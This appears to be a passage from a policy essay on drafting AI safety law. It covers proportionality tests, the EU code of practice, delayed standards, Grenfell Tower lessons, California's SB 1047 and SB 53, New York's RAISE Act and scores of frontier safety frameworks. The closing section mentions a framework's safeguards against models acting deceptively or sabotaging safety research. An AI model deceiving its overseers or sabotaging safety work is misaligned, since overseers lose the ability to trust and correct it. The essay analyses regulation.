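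If "proportionate" meant a factor of 1, the developer in the example could drop its identity checks. But the Taskforce's wording doesn't specify a factor, so companies and inspectors would still argue about how much is enough, and they could no longer rely on 75 years of case law on the word "gross".

The complaint about ratchets also applies better to nuclear power than to frontier AI, because the nuclear industry has decades of operating data and many of the risks in dispute are already tiny. A drafter can deal with the problem more directly by setting a statutory floor, a level of risk below which the company has no duty to do more. ONR already usually stops seeking improvements below its lower numerical level, but the legal duty continues, so a cautious company may keep spending.

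There is still a good reason to favour safety when the balance is close. The company controls most of the figures and saves the money, while other people face the danger. A factor above 1 partly corrects for that.

### When companies estimate their own risk

At a factor of 3, a developer that revises its estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,200 no longer needs identity checks and saves £8 million a year. Nobody could show from experience that the new figure is wrong. The developer may be acting honestly, since several methods are defensible and it may happen to prefer the one that gives the lower estimate.

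Putting the burden of proof on the company helps if the law defines what counts as proof. HSE expects a company to vary its assumptions and check whether the result holds. According to its checklist, some inputs could be wrong by a factor of three or more. If a safeguard fails the proportionality test by less than that, the company has not made a compelling case for leaving it out.

In the example, human review costs 15 times its estimated benefit. If the true benefit could be three times the estimate, review might cost only 5 times its benefit. The developer could then safely reject it under a legal factor of 3, but not under a legal factor of 10. If the true benefit could be 32 times the estimate, even a legal factor of 3 would let the developer safely reject only safeguards that cost more than 96 times their estimated benefit. A rule this demanding would make the comparison of cost and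 benefit nearly irrelevant, which is a reason for the regulator to narrow the range of estimates before applying the rule.

### Catastrophe and precaution

An expected loss gives a small chance of a disaster the same weight as frequent minor accidents that do the same harm on average. In an example from HSE's checklist, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, injure 40 permanently and injure another 300 less severely. Its chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At the official 2003 values, which put a death at £1,336,800, eliminating the explosion is worth £9,283. Even if that figure is multiplied by 10, the company would have to spend only about £93,000 over the life of the plant. The arithmetic is right, because the explosion has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of ever happening, but many people would expect a company to spend more to prevent 20 deaths.

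HSE partly agrees. It thinks society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each, and that judgements of gross disproportion should reflect this. The factor therefore rises with the number of people at risk.

A second problem, which a higher factor doesn't solve, is deciding how large an attack to include. Suppose an attack ten times as damaging is always ten times less likely. The £10 billion attack adds £10 million to the yearly expected loss. A £100 billion attack at 1 in 10,000 adds another £10 million, and so does a £1 trillion attack at 1 in 100,000. If the analyst stops at £10 trillion, the total is £40 million and a factor of 3 does not require human review. If the analyst goes on to £100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the total is £50 million and the same factor does require it. The analyst can't determine the right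 stopping point from data on ordinary attacks. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) shows that under some assumptions about extreme outcomes the expected loss has no limit, in which case the balance would justify any expense.

A ceiling is more workable for damage on that scale. The regulator still needs a probability, but it doesn't have to price the collapse of a country's power supply or compare that price with a developer's wage bill.

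Supporters of the precautionary principle object more broadly that balancing lets companies treat uncertainty as if it were safety. The fault is often in how people do the balancing. Suppose a developer thinks the chance of an attack is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, with both equally plausible. It might settle on a middle figure of 1 in 1,000, at which the test, with a factor of 3, requires the filter and identity checks. But the average of the two probabilities is about 1 in 198, at which the test also requires human review. High estimates strongly influence a correctly calculated expected loss. The clause should therefore require an average of the plausible estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be right, rather than a "central" or "most likely" figure.

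Precaution adds more when nobody can confidently assign probabilities. The EU code recognises the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, and has developers consider where current trends in research and adoption are heading. Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because precautions also carry risks. Making a model refuse every security question, for example, carries risks too. Sunstein still supported special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Since 2000, European Commission policy has required precautionary measures to be proportionate and open to review as evidence arrives. A temporary limit on who may use an AI model fits this policy well, since it reduces the danger while producing evidence about how people use the model.

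### Costs that fall on other people

The British balance counts the harm to everyone but only the company's own costs. If the identity checks delay the work of legitimate security teams and cost them £20 million a year, the total cost of the checks is £28 million, more than nine times their benefit. A regulator that used the British rule and a factor of 3 would still require the checks, because it would count only the company's £8 million.

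The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce makes a similar point about power stations. By its figures, one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. Regulators are not allowed to consider the benefits of building the reactor sooner when they decide on a particular safety measure. The Taskforce wants the government, rather than inspectors, to count these benefits when setting general levels of tolerable risk.

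This division makes sense for AI too. If each developer could count its users' losses, it could defend almost any omission by forecasting large benefits from an unrestricted model. A regulator can consult users, estimate those losses once and account for them in the factor.

One kind of loss to users does belong in the individual balance: added risk from the hazard that the measure is meant to reduce. HSE deducts any risk that a measure transfers to other people if it comes from the same hazard. If a fan blows toxic fumes out of a workshop and into the street, HSE counts only the net reduction in risk. Similarly, a filter that refuses a hospital's security team leaves the hospital more open to the attacks that the filter is meant to prevent, so the developer should subtract that added risk from the filter's benefit.

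Safeguards can also drive a developer's customers to a less careful competitor, which moves the danger instead of reducing it. Applying the same estimates and factors to every developer removes most of this effect within a country, but it can't cover foreign companies or models people have already downloaded.

Developers may therefore want to count only the risk their model adds to what is already available. The EU code accepts this for security against theft, so a developer need not protect a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. That is reasonable, because a thief would gain little. It would be dangerous as a general baseline for release, because one careless company could lower the standard for everyone else by publishing a powerful model.

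### What the regulator can fix in advance

Much of the uncertainty in a proportionality duty comes from questions that every developer has to answer separately, though a regulator could answer some of them once for all developers.

It would be most useful for the regulator to publish shared estimates. HSE does this for harm, with standard values for deaths, injuries and illnesses, so companies don't argue about the value of a life. An AI regulator could publish a range of costs for a week-long failure of a hospital network, and a range of probabilities that a model at each level of tested ability would cause one. Developers with similar models would then start from similar figures. An error in a shared estimate can mislead every company at once, so the regulator should explain its method and revise the figures after incidents.

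Default factors are easier to set. They could rise in steps with the number of people at risk, and a developer that wanted a lower one would have to justify it. The regulator should also avoid adding caution twice by accident. If its estimates are already three times its best guess, applying a factor of 3 has the effect of a factor of 9.

With a list of minimum safeguards, the most common cases would not need a proportionality test. HSE does not let a company use a cost-benefit analysis to reject relevant good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. HSE also warns that a practice can be universal in an industry and still not be good enough, so the regulator should not simply copy what most developers do.

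A clause for the model that finds software flaws might read as follows, with numbers that a legislature would have to choose for itself:

> (1) A developer shall take every safeguard against its model helping an attacker to enter a network, unless the developer shows that the safeguard's yearly cost is more than three times the yearly harm it would prevent. The factor is ten if an attack could kill more than 100 people.
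>
> (2) Harm includes harm to any person. Cost means only what the developer spends or permanently loses because of the safeguard, minus what the safeguard saves it. The developer's size and finances are irrelevant.
>
> (3) The developer shall begin with the regulator's list of minimum safeguards, which it may not reject because of their cost. It shall then consider further safeguards one at a time, starting with the best value.
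>
> (4) The developer shall use the regulator's published estimates unless it has better evidence. If several estimates are plausible, it shall use their average, weighted by how likely each is to be right.
>
> (5) Whatever the cost of further safeguards, the developer shall not release the model if the remaining yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 100 people, multiplied by the regulator's safety margin, exceeds the regulator's limit.

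Developers would probably contest the exception for "better evidence" most, because a lower risk estimate could save them millions. The regulator could require them to submit such evidence before they calculate which safeguards they could drop as a result, and to submit evidence of higher risk as well.

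## Combining a general duty with named methods

A list of minimum safeguards makes a proportionality duty easier to apply, and many safety laws add detail to other broad duties in the same way. The statute sets an objective, such as keeping attackers from using a model to enter a hospital's network, and a code, standard or guidance document names methods for meeting it. A developer that uses those methods gets some legal benefit, while one that uses its own method has to show that the method is good enough.

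### What following the list is worth

The legal benefit matters most after something has gone wrong. Suppose the regulator's list for the model that finds software flaws names refusal training and a filter. The developer uses both, and an attacker still gets past them. The law could treat the developer's use of the list in three ways:

- Safe harbour: the developer has complied, even if the methods were plainly inadequate for its model.
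- Presumption of conformity: the developer has complied unless the regulator shows that the safeguards fell short of the objective.
- Evidence: the regulator or court takes account of the listed methods along with everything else, including any warnings from the developer's own testers.

A presumption also means that the developer wins if neither side can show whether the filter was adequate. Without one, the developer may lose. Tests of AI safeguards are often inconclusive, so a presumption could determine the outcome of many cases.

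An equivalence clause lets a developer use an unlisted method if it can prove that the method works as well as a listed one. The developer will do this only if the saving justifies the cost of proof. Suppose the listed filter costs £2 million a year and an equally good one costs £1.6 million. If the evidence costs £1 million, the developer breaks even after two and a half years. Few companies would risk that if the regulator revised its list every year. If the regulator published the alternatives it accepted and five developers shared the cost of the evidence, each would break even in six months. The regulator would have to make later users pay their share, or each company would wait for another to go first.

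### Inside the EU safety code

The EU's safety code, published in July 2025, is strictest about methods in its security rules. Under Measure 6.2, developers must use the methods in Appendix 4 or others that achieve the same objectives. One objective is the "prevention of unauthorised access to model parameters during transport and at rest", where parameters are the learned numbers that make up a model. The method listed for this objective is to encrypt the parameters "with at least 256-bit security" and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that protects secret keys inside a computer.

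Suppose a developer prefers to keep its keys in hardware security modules, separate devices that each serve many computers. Samwald and colleagues require it to justify the substitute in its Model Report, the document that developers send to the AI Office about each model. The justification might read:

> The developer keeps its encryption keys in hardware security modules instead of on a Trusted Platform Module in each server. The modules release a key only to a server that proves it is running approved software. The parameters remain encrypted with 256-bit security. As with the listed method, someone who steals a drive gets no key. The new weakness is that an attacker could take over an approved server and request one, so two employees must approve each server and the modules log every request. An outside team with a copied drive and one employee's password spent 20 working days trying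 to decrypt the parameters and failed. This justification would no longer hold if one employee could approve a server alone.

The code requires only an explanation of how the substitute achieves the objective, so a developer could file much less. An inspector should first look for any new weakness the substitute introduces, because substitutes often block one line of attack but open another.

Taken literally, "prevention" would mean that nobody ever gets unauthorised access, and even the listed method can't guarantee that. Measure 6.1 makes the objective more workable by having the developer specify which attackers it is defending against. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

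The AI Office does not have to approve a substitute in advance. The developer must submit the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, though the Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. The interim report doesn't have to justify a security substitute. Thieves could steal the parameters long before release, so the developer may have relied on the substitute for months by the time the Office reads the justification.

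The code gives developers much more freedom to choose safeguards against misuse and other dangerous behaviour. Measure 5.1 requires the safeguards to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaking. It lists eight kinds only as examples, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse requests and limiting access to vetted users. A developer can omit any of them without explaining why. But using five of the eight would not be enough if attackers could get past all the developer's safeguards in an hour. The developer must also describe the safeguards it uses, how they meet the requirement and what their limitations are.

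This difference fits Schuett and colleagues' conclusion that experts can be more prescriptive about security than about preventing misuse. The code goes further for internal management. Under Measure 8.1, a developer is presumed to have allocated responsibilities properly if, among other things, a board committee oversees the risks and a senior manager with no responsibility for research or products monitors them. The AI Office can check most of this from an organisation chart, but not whether anyone listens to that manager.

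Recital (f) encourages developers to improve on current methods. If they can show "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" from a more efficient alternative, the code treats that alternative as an advance that others should consider adopting. The recital is a guide to interpretation. It compares the results of two methods, whereas the test in Measure 6.2 is whether the substitute achieves the objective.

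Whether a new method is compared with the listed method or with the objective matters if the listed method is weak. Suppose a listed filter stops 60% of attacks and the objective requires 95%. A new filter that stops 65% would pass a comparison with the listed filter but fail the objective. A drafter should therefore use the objective as the test if it is measurable, and the listed method only as a fallback.

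The code's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best at a given time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A developer therefore can't prove that its method is state of the art by showing that all its competitors use it. The code requires at least state-of-the-art techniques when testers try to draw out a model's full abilities.

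The required level for safeguards is less clear. They must be "appropriate", and the glossary says best practice can be enough if it achieves the purpose. But recital (a) says appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. A developer could therefore cite the glossary to defend an ordinary filter, and the AI Office could cite the recital to challenge it. The developer must record why it chose the method, so the Office can at least examine its reasons.

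German law has an even stricter standard. In a 1978 decision on the Kalkar nuclear reactor, the Federal Constitutional Court distinguished generally accepted rules of technology, the state of the art, and the state of science and technology. Under the last and strictest of these, an operator must take the precautions that current science considers necessary, and the authority must refuse the licence if engineers can't yet build them. In the EU code, the separate test of whether the remaining risk is acceptable serves this purpose.

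The final code, like its first draft, is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, as Samwald and colleagues state. A signatory could in principle follow every measure and still violate the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance and lists 21 companies that have signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

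Unlike the code, a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Developers of these models therefore have less certainty than a presumption would give them, but the AI Office can act on new evidence without having to rebut one. This arrangement is reasonable while the methods are immature.

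### When the detail is late

The AI Act leaves more of the detail to be set later for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to control a medical device. For example, it requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and relies on standards to specify how a company can achieve and demonstrate that level.

The Commission first asks two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. Their experts draft and approve it, and the Commission checks it against the Act. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption takes effect. Authorities can still act against a system that meets the Act's requirements but turns out to be dangerous. The Commission therefore overstated the protection in a February 2026 reply to the EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints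 about EU institutions, when it wrote that companies relying on such a standard are "automatically deemed compliant".

The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Galisai (2026) explains that AI is hard to standardise because systems behave unpredictably, depend on their data and change over their lifetime, and because methods for evaluating them are immature. He proposes general standards for processes and evidence, with separate profiles that set pass marks for each sector. This would let the general work proceed first, but companies might have to collect evidence for some time before they knew what result they needed.

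In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that they also cut the number of stages before publication, and that several members of the technical committee warned that the changes could undermine consensus.

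The legislature then postponed the duties. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

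The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) justifies the delay by saying that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Without standards, each company would have had to interpret the broad requirements itself, and perhaps redo the work when a standard appeared. Countries were also late in setting up their authorities and the arrangements for checking systems, so a company that needed an outside assessment might have had nobody to carry it out.

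The case against the delay is that a standard is only one way to comply, and the duties would have been binding without it. Job applicants and borrowers now have to wait another 16 months for protection. Companies that prepared on time have spent money that slower competitors could save or postpone. The delay also has a permanent effect. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market when the duties start is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A hiring tool first sold in October 2027 could therefore stay outside the duties for years, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply from the start.

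The case for delay is strongest for requirements with no established method, such as deciding what level of accuracy is appropriate. It is weaker for keeping records and writing technical documentation, which companies can do adequately without a standard. The legislature could have kept those duties on schedule and postponed only the rest.

The Commission proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with a final deadline, but the legislature chose fixed dates. Fixed dates give companies more certainty and remove a reason to delay drafting the standards, since a late standard no longer postpones the duties. But the duties may now begin before the standards are ready.

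Only one standard, EN 18286, was complete when European Parliament Research updated its briefing on 21 October 2026. It deals with quality management, meaning the internal procedures a company uses to meet its duties. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says the standard also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. But the presumption covers only Article 17, the Act's quality management requirement, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). A company that follows EN 18286 still has to show by other means that its data and human oversight are good enough.

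CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June, and according to Digital Policy Alert, it took effect for the AI Act on 14 October. If other standards also need about four months between approval and publication in the Official Journal, one approved at the end of December 2026 would take effect around the end of April 2027. Companies would have seven months to apply it before the December deadline. A standard approved after early August 2027 would miss that deadline.

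A law that leaves detail to later standards needs a fallback in case they are not ready. Under the AI Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver, and following these gives a presumption of compliance, as following the standards would. A drafter could go further and require the regulator to publish interim methods a year before the duty starts if no standard is ready by then.

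### Small aircraft: a fallback from the old rules

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a better fallback when it rewrote its design rules for small aircraft, those with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum take-off weight of 19,000 pounds. The old rules were often very specific, such as those prescribing the general shapes of the flap and landing gear knobs to keep pilots from confusing them. Since August 2017, the rules have instead required controls that let a qualified crew do its tasks and that minimise errors.

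The detail moved into standards written by a committee of manufacturers, regulators and others at ASTM International, a private standards body. In 2018 the FAA accepted a first group of these standards, some only with changes, as one way to comply but not the only way. It also accepted most of the old rules as a way to meet the new objectives, so manufacturers could keep using familiar methods while the committee worked, except in a few areas where the FAA wanted more safety.

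Supporters of the rewrite argued that the old rules made it slow and expensive to introduce new technology, including safety equipment. A committee can revise a standard without waiting for the FAA to amend its regulations, but the FAA must still accept the new version. Accident figures are weak evidence of whether the change has made flying safer, because most small aircraft in use are older than the new rules.

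The American rules are stricter about alternatives than the EU code. An aircraft manufacturer can propose its own method, but the FAA has to accept it as a way to comply. Under the code, a developer can adopt a security substitute and explain it later. Prior approval suits aircraft because the FAA has experienced engineers and a design may stay in production for decades. It would be harder to run for an AI regulator that has few staff and oversees models that change every few months. The regulator could compromise by requiring approval only for substitutes that protect against the most severe harms, and by letting developers proceed if it hasn't responded within 30 days, without counting that as acceptance of the method.

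### Grenfell Tower: guidance that became the rule

English building law also combined an objective with named methods. The external walls of a building had to "adequately resist the spread of fire", and government guidance, Approved Document B, described ways to achieve this. Under the Building Act 1984, following the guidance tended to show compliance but did not prove it. The guidance therefore had a legal status close to that of the EU safety code.

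On 14 June 2017, a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the walls in panels with a plastic core between thin aluminium sheets. In its first report, in 2019, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the panels were the main reason the fire spread so quickly. It concluded that the walls did not meet the legal objective and had actively promoted the fire.

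The Inquiry's final report, published in 2024, found that people in the construction industry had treated the guidance as a definitive statement of the law. The guidance was also defective, because it accepted a "Class 0" rating for the outer surface of a wall, based on small-scale tests that were unsuitable for panels with a combustible core. In 2001, panels of this kind had burned violently in a large-scale test for the government, which kept the results confidential and left Class 0 in the guidance.

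Manufacturers made matters worse, because a designer who looked beyond the guidance would have found misleading evidence. The Inquiry found that Arconic, which made the panels, had deliberately concealed how dangerous they were in the form used at Grenfell. Celotex, which made most of the insulation behind them, had added fire-resistant boards to a test wall and then marketed the product without disclosing this.

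This history suggests that companies may treat the EU code as complete even though it says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. English law had a similar rule, but the industry still treated the guidance as complete. A company that follows an official document feels safe, and an inspector with many cases can check compliance with a document faster than with a broad objective. The Inquiry recommended that every section of the guidance warn readers that following it does not necessarily satisfy the law. Such a warning is easy to add and probably helps a little, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking whether the method works on a particular building.

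The broad objective was still valuable. Because the law required walls to resist fire, the Inquiry could find that Grenfell's walls broke the law, whatever the guidance allowed. If the law had required only a Class 0 surface, anyone whose panels had that rating could have argued that the panels were lawful. In 2018 the government added a ban on combustible materials in the external walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall, with some exceptions. This specific rule was appropriate because by then the danger was well understood and builders had safer materials.

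A clause for the model that finds software flaws could keep the advantages of a list without repeating the mistake:

> (1) A developer shall prevent its model from giving material help to anyone who attacks a computer network.
>
> (2) The regulator shall presume that a developer complies if it uses every method on the regulator's list. The presumption ends if the developer knows, or reasonable testing would have shown, that these methods do not achieve the objective for its model.
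>
> (3) A developer may replace a listed method if it first gives the regulator evidence that the replacement achieves the objective.
>
> (4) A developer or tester that finds a listed method inadequate shall tell the regulator within 15 days. The regulator shall publish a warning unless that would help attackers.
>
> (5) If the regulator has no current list, the objective still applies.

Paragraph (2) would have denied the presumption to a company that concealed bad test results. Paragraph (4) would have applied to the manufacturers' tests and to the government's 2001 test, although a law can't guarantee that officials act on what they learn.

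### Who writes the detail

When a law combines a general duty with a list of named methods, whoever writes the list largely determines how strict the law is in practice. Independent experts drafted the EU safety code in a process open to companies and other interested groups. Private bodies write harmonised standards through a process that the European Commission describes as "market driven and consensus-based".

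A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC called JTC 21 drafts the AI standards. By the Commission's account, seven of its officials observe the committee but don't vote or draft. The Commission can refuse to give legal effect to a finished standard, but it can't dictate the technical content. If it accepts a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw that recognition.

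Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. It had asked the Commission who the experts worked for, and the Commission replied that it held no documents showing this. Outsiders therefore can't easily check the complaint, though the Commission's reply doesn't prove it.

Companies can influence a standard without doing anything improper. They can pay engineers to attend meetings for years, which few charities or universities can afford. They also have most of the data on how AI systems perform. Because the committee works by consensus, a determined group can delay a strict proposal or weaken it until others accept it. The emergency measures of 2025 may have strengthened the companies' advantage, since the small drafting group was to consist of people who were already active.

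But a committee without company engineers could easily produce a standard that nobody can apply. Experts from ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, also worked on EN 18286 from the beginning. The Commission says about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, so it did not rely entirely on the committee's judgement.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to finished standards, but it did not decide whether the public can also see how a committee reached its decisions. Corporate Europe Observatory had also complained that JTC 21's agendas, minutes and membership were not public. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called these issues "significant" in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting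 concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*). Two days later, her office announced that she had asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

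A statute can address part of the problem by giving a list legal effect only if the people who wrote it disclose their employers and funding publicly and explain in writing why they rejected stricter proposals. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended that the bodies advising on building guidance also include academics and people who had not served on similar bodies. For AI, a government could pay independent researchers and consumer groups to attend drafting meetings, as the EU already does for some organisations in standardisation.

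The regulator's power to refuse a weak standard is less useful if the standard arrives just before a deadline. If it rejects the only draft, companies have no official method to follow and will ask for another postponement. The regulator's own interim methods would make its refusal more credible, because companies would still have something to use.

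## Judging whether the duty has been met

Whoever writes the detailed requirements, a regulator or court has to decide whether a company complied. It can compare the company's conduct with a list of techniques, the plan the company published, or precautions proportionate to the danger.

These comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same facts. Suppose the developer of the model that finds software flaws uses every method on the regulator's list. Its published plan also promises that an employee will review any suspicious account within 24 hours. An attacker then uses the model for five days before anyone looks at the account. The developer complied with the list but broke its own plan, and it would have broken the plan even if the account had turned out to be harmless. Whether its safeguards were adequate depends on how dangerous the model was, how many accounts looked suspicious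 and what faster review would have cost.

| Yardstick | What the regulator has to prove | What the company has to prove | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of techniques | A listed technique was missing | An exemption, or a substitute that the law accepts | Logs, settings, tests on the live product |
| The company's plan | What the plan promised, and that the company did something else | Usually nothing, though it will offer its own reading of the plan | Dated versions of the plan, release records, employees' testimony |
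| Adequacy | The safeguards were too weak for the danger, unless the law reverses the burden | If the law reverses the burden, that the safeguards were good enough | Test results, expert opinion, other companies' practice, what the company knew beforehand |

If the law's list of required techniques includes a filter, the regulator needs proof that the filter ran all year, not only on the day of the inspection. Only the company has that proof, so the law can require it to keep logs and treat any period without logs as a period without the filter. The list also has to specify the filter's settings, because otherwise a company could comply with a filter that blocks only requests containing the word "hack".

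### From reasonable care to published promises

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, would have judged developers on whether their precautions were adequate. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. It also barred them from releasing a model that still posed such a risk.

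The bill listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risk. None was conclusive, so following a plan would have been evidence of care but not a complete defence. The bill required the plan to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it, and required an independent auditor to examine compliance every year.

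Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 mainly because of its scope, not because reasonable care was too vague. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. Yet the law he signed a year later kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and dropped the duty of care.

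The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentions care only in its findings, where legislators wrote that safety would depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Findings explain a law's purpose but don't bind anyone. The law instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security and the risks from using models internally.

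To win a case over the framework, the Attorney General has to show what the developer committed to and that it did something else. Danger to the public affects only the size of the penalty. The statute has an exception for misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but none for failing to follow the framework, so a developer that honestly misread its own framework could still be liable.

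Developers can also change the document. They must publish a material change within 30 days and justify it, but the statute sets no standard for the justification. A developer might weaken a promise, release a model and publish the change three weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that only the published version counts, but the statute is unclear on this.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee's later analysis shows that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to incidents that cause actual harm.

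New York followed a similar course with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 while complaining that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments of March 2026 removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, rather than spelling out what counted as one.

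| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE as first signed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must safeguards be adequate? | Yes, under a duty of reasonable care | No | No release at an unreasonable risk | No |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | Yearly | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

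SB 1047 reserved its percentage penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has slightly stricter content requirements than SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also make rules to implement the Act, including further reporting requirements, but it is less clear whether this power would let the office reject a weak framework. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), a bill from May, would require the office to set minimum standards by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels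 of catastrophic risk". This would bring back the idea of unreasonable risk, but a regulator would define it in advance.

### What the published frameworks promise

A duty to follow a plan is only as strict as the plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

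The researchers also calculated what a company would score if, on each criterion, it adopted the best practice any of the 12 had promised. This "peer ceiling" was 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, meaning the safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

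The gap is widest for governance, where companies could copy established practice from other industries. Yet the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Even the best promises combined would score only 39% on risk analysis. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because companies used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

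These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The criteria mostly record whether a company made a commitment, not how good the commitment is, and scoring is partly subjective. The study is therefore weak evidence about how safe each company is but good evidence about what a regulator could enforce. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, so they could keep those promises without taking the steps.

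A duty to follow one's own plan can discourage developers from making precise commitments. A developer that promises to review suspicious accounts within 24 hours can be caught missing the deadline, so it has a reason to promise review "as appropriate" instead, which it could hardly violate. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. SB 1047's requirement that a third party be able to check compliance would have limited this problem. A regulator applying it could send back "we may pause development if risks are severe" and accept "we will not release the model while it completes more than one in a hundred of the listed intrusion tasks with its safeguards on".

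### The first public allegation under SB 53

A safety promise that can be read two ways can lead to a dispute over whether it was kept, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

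OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

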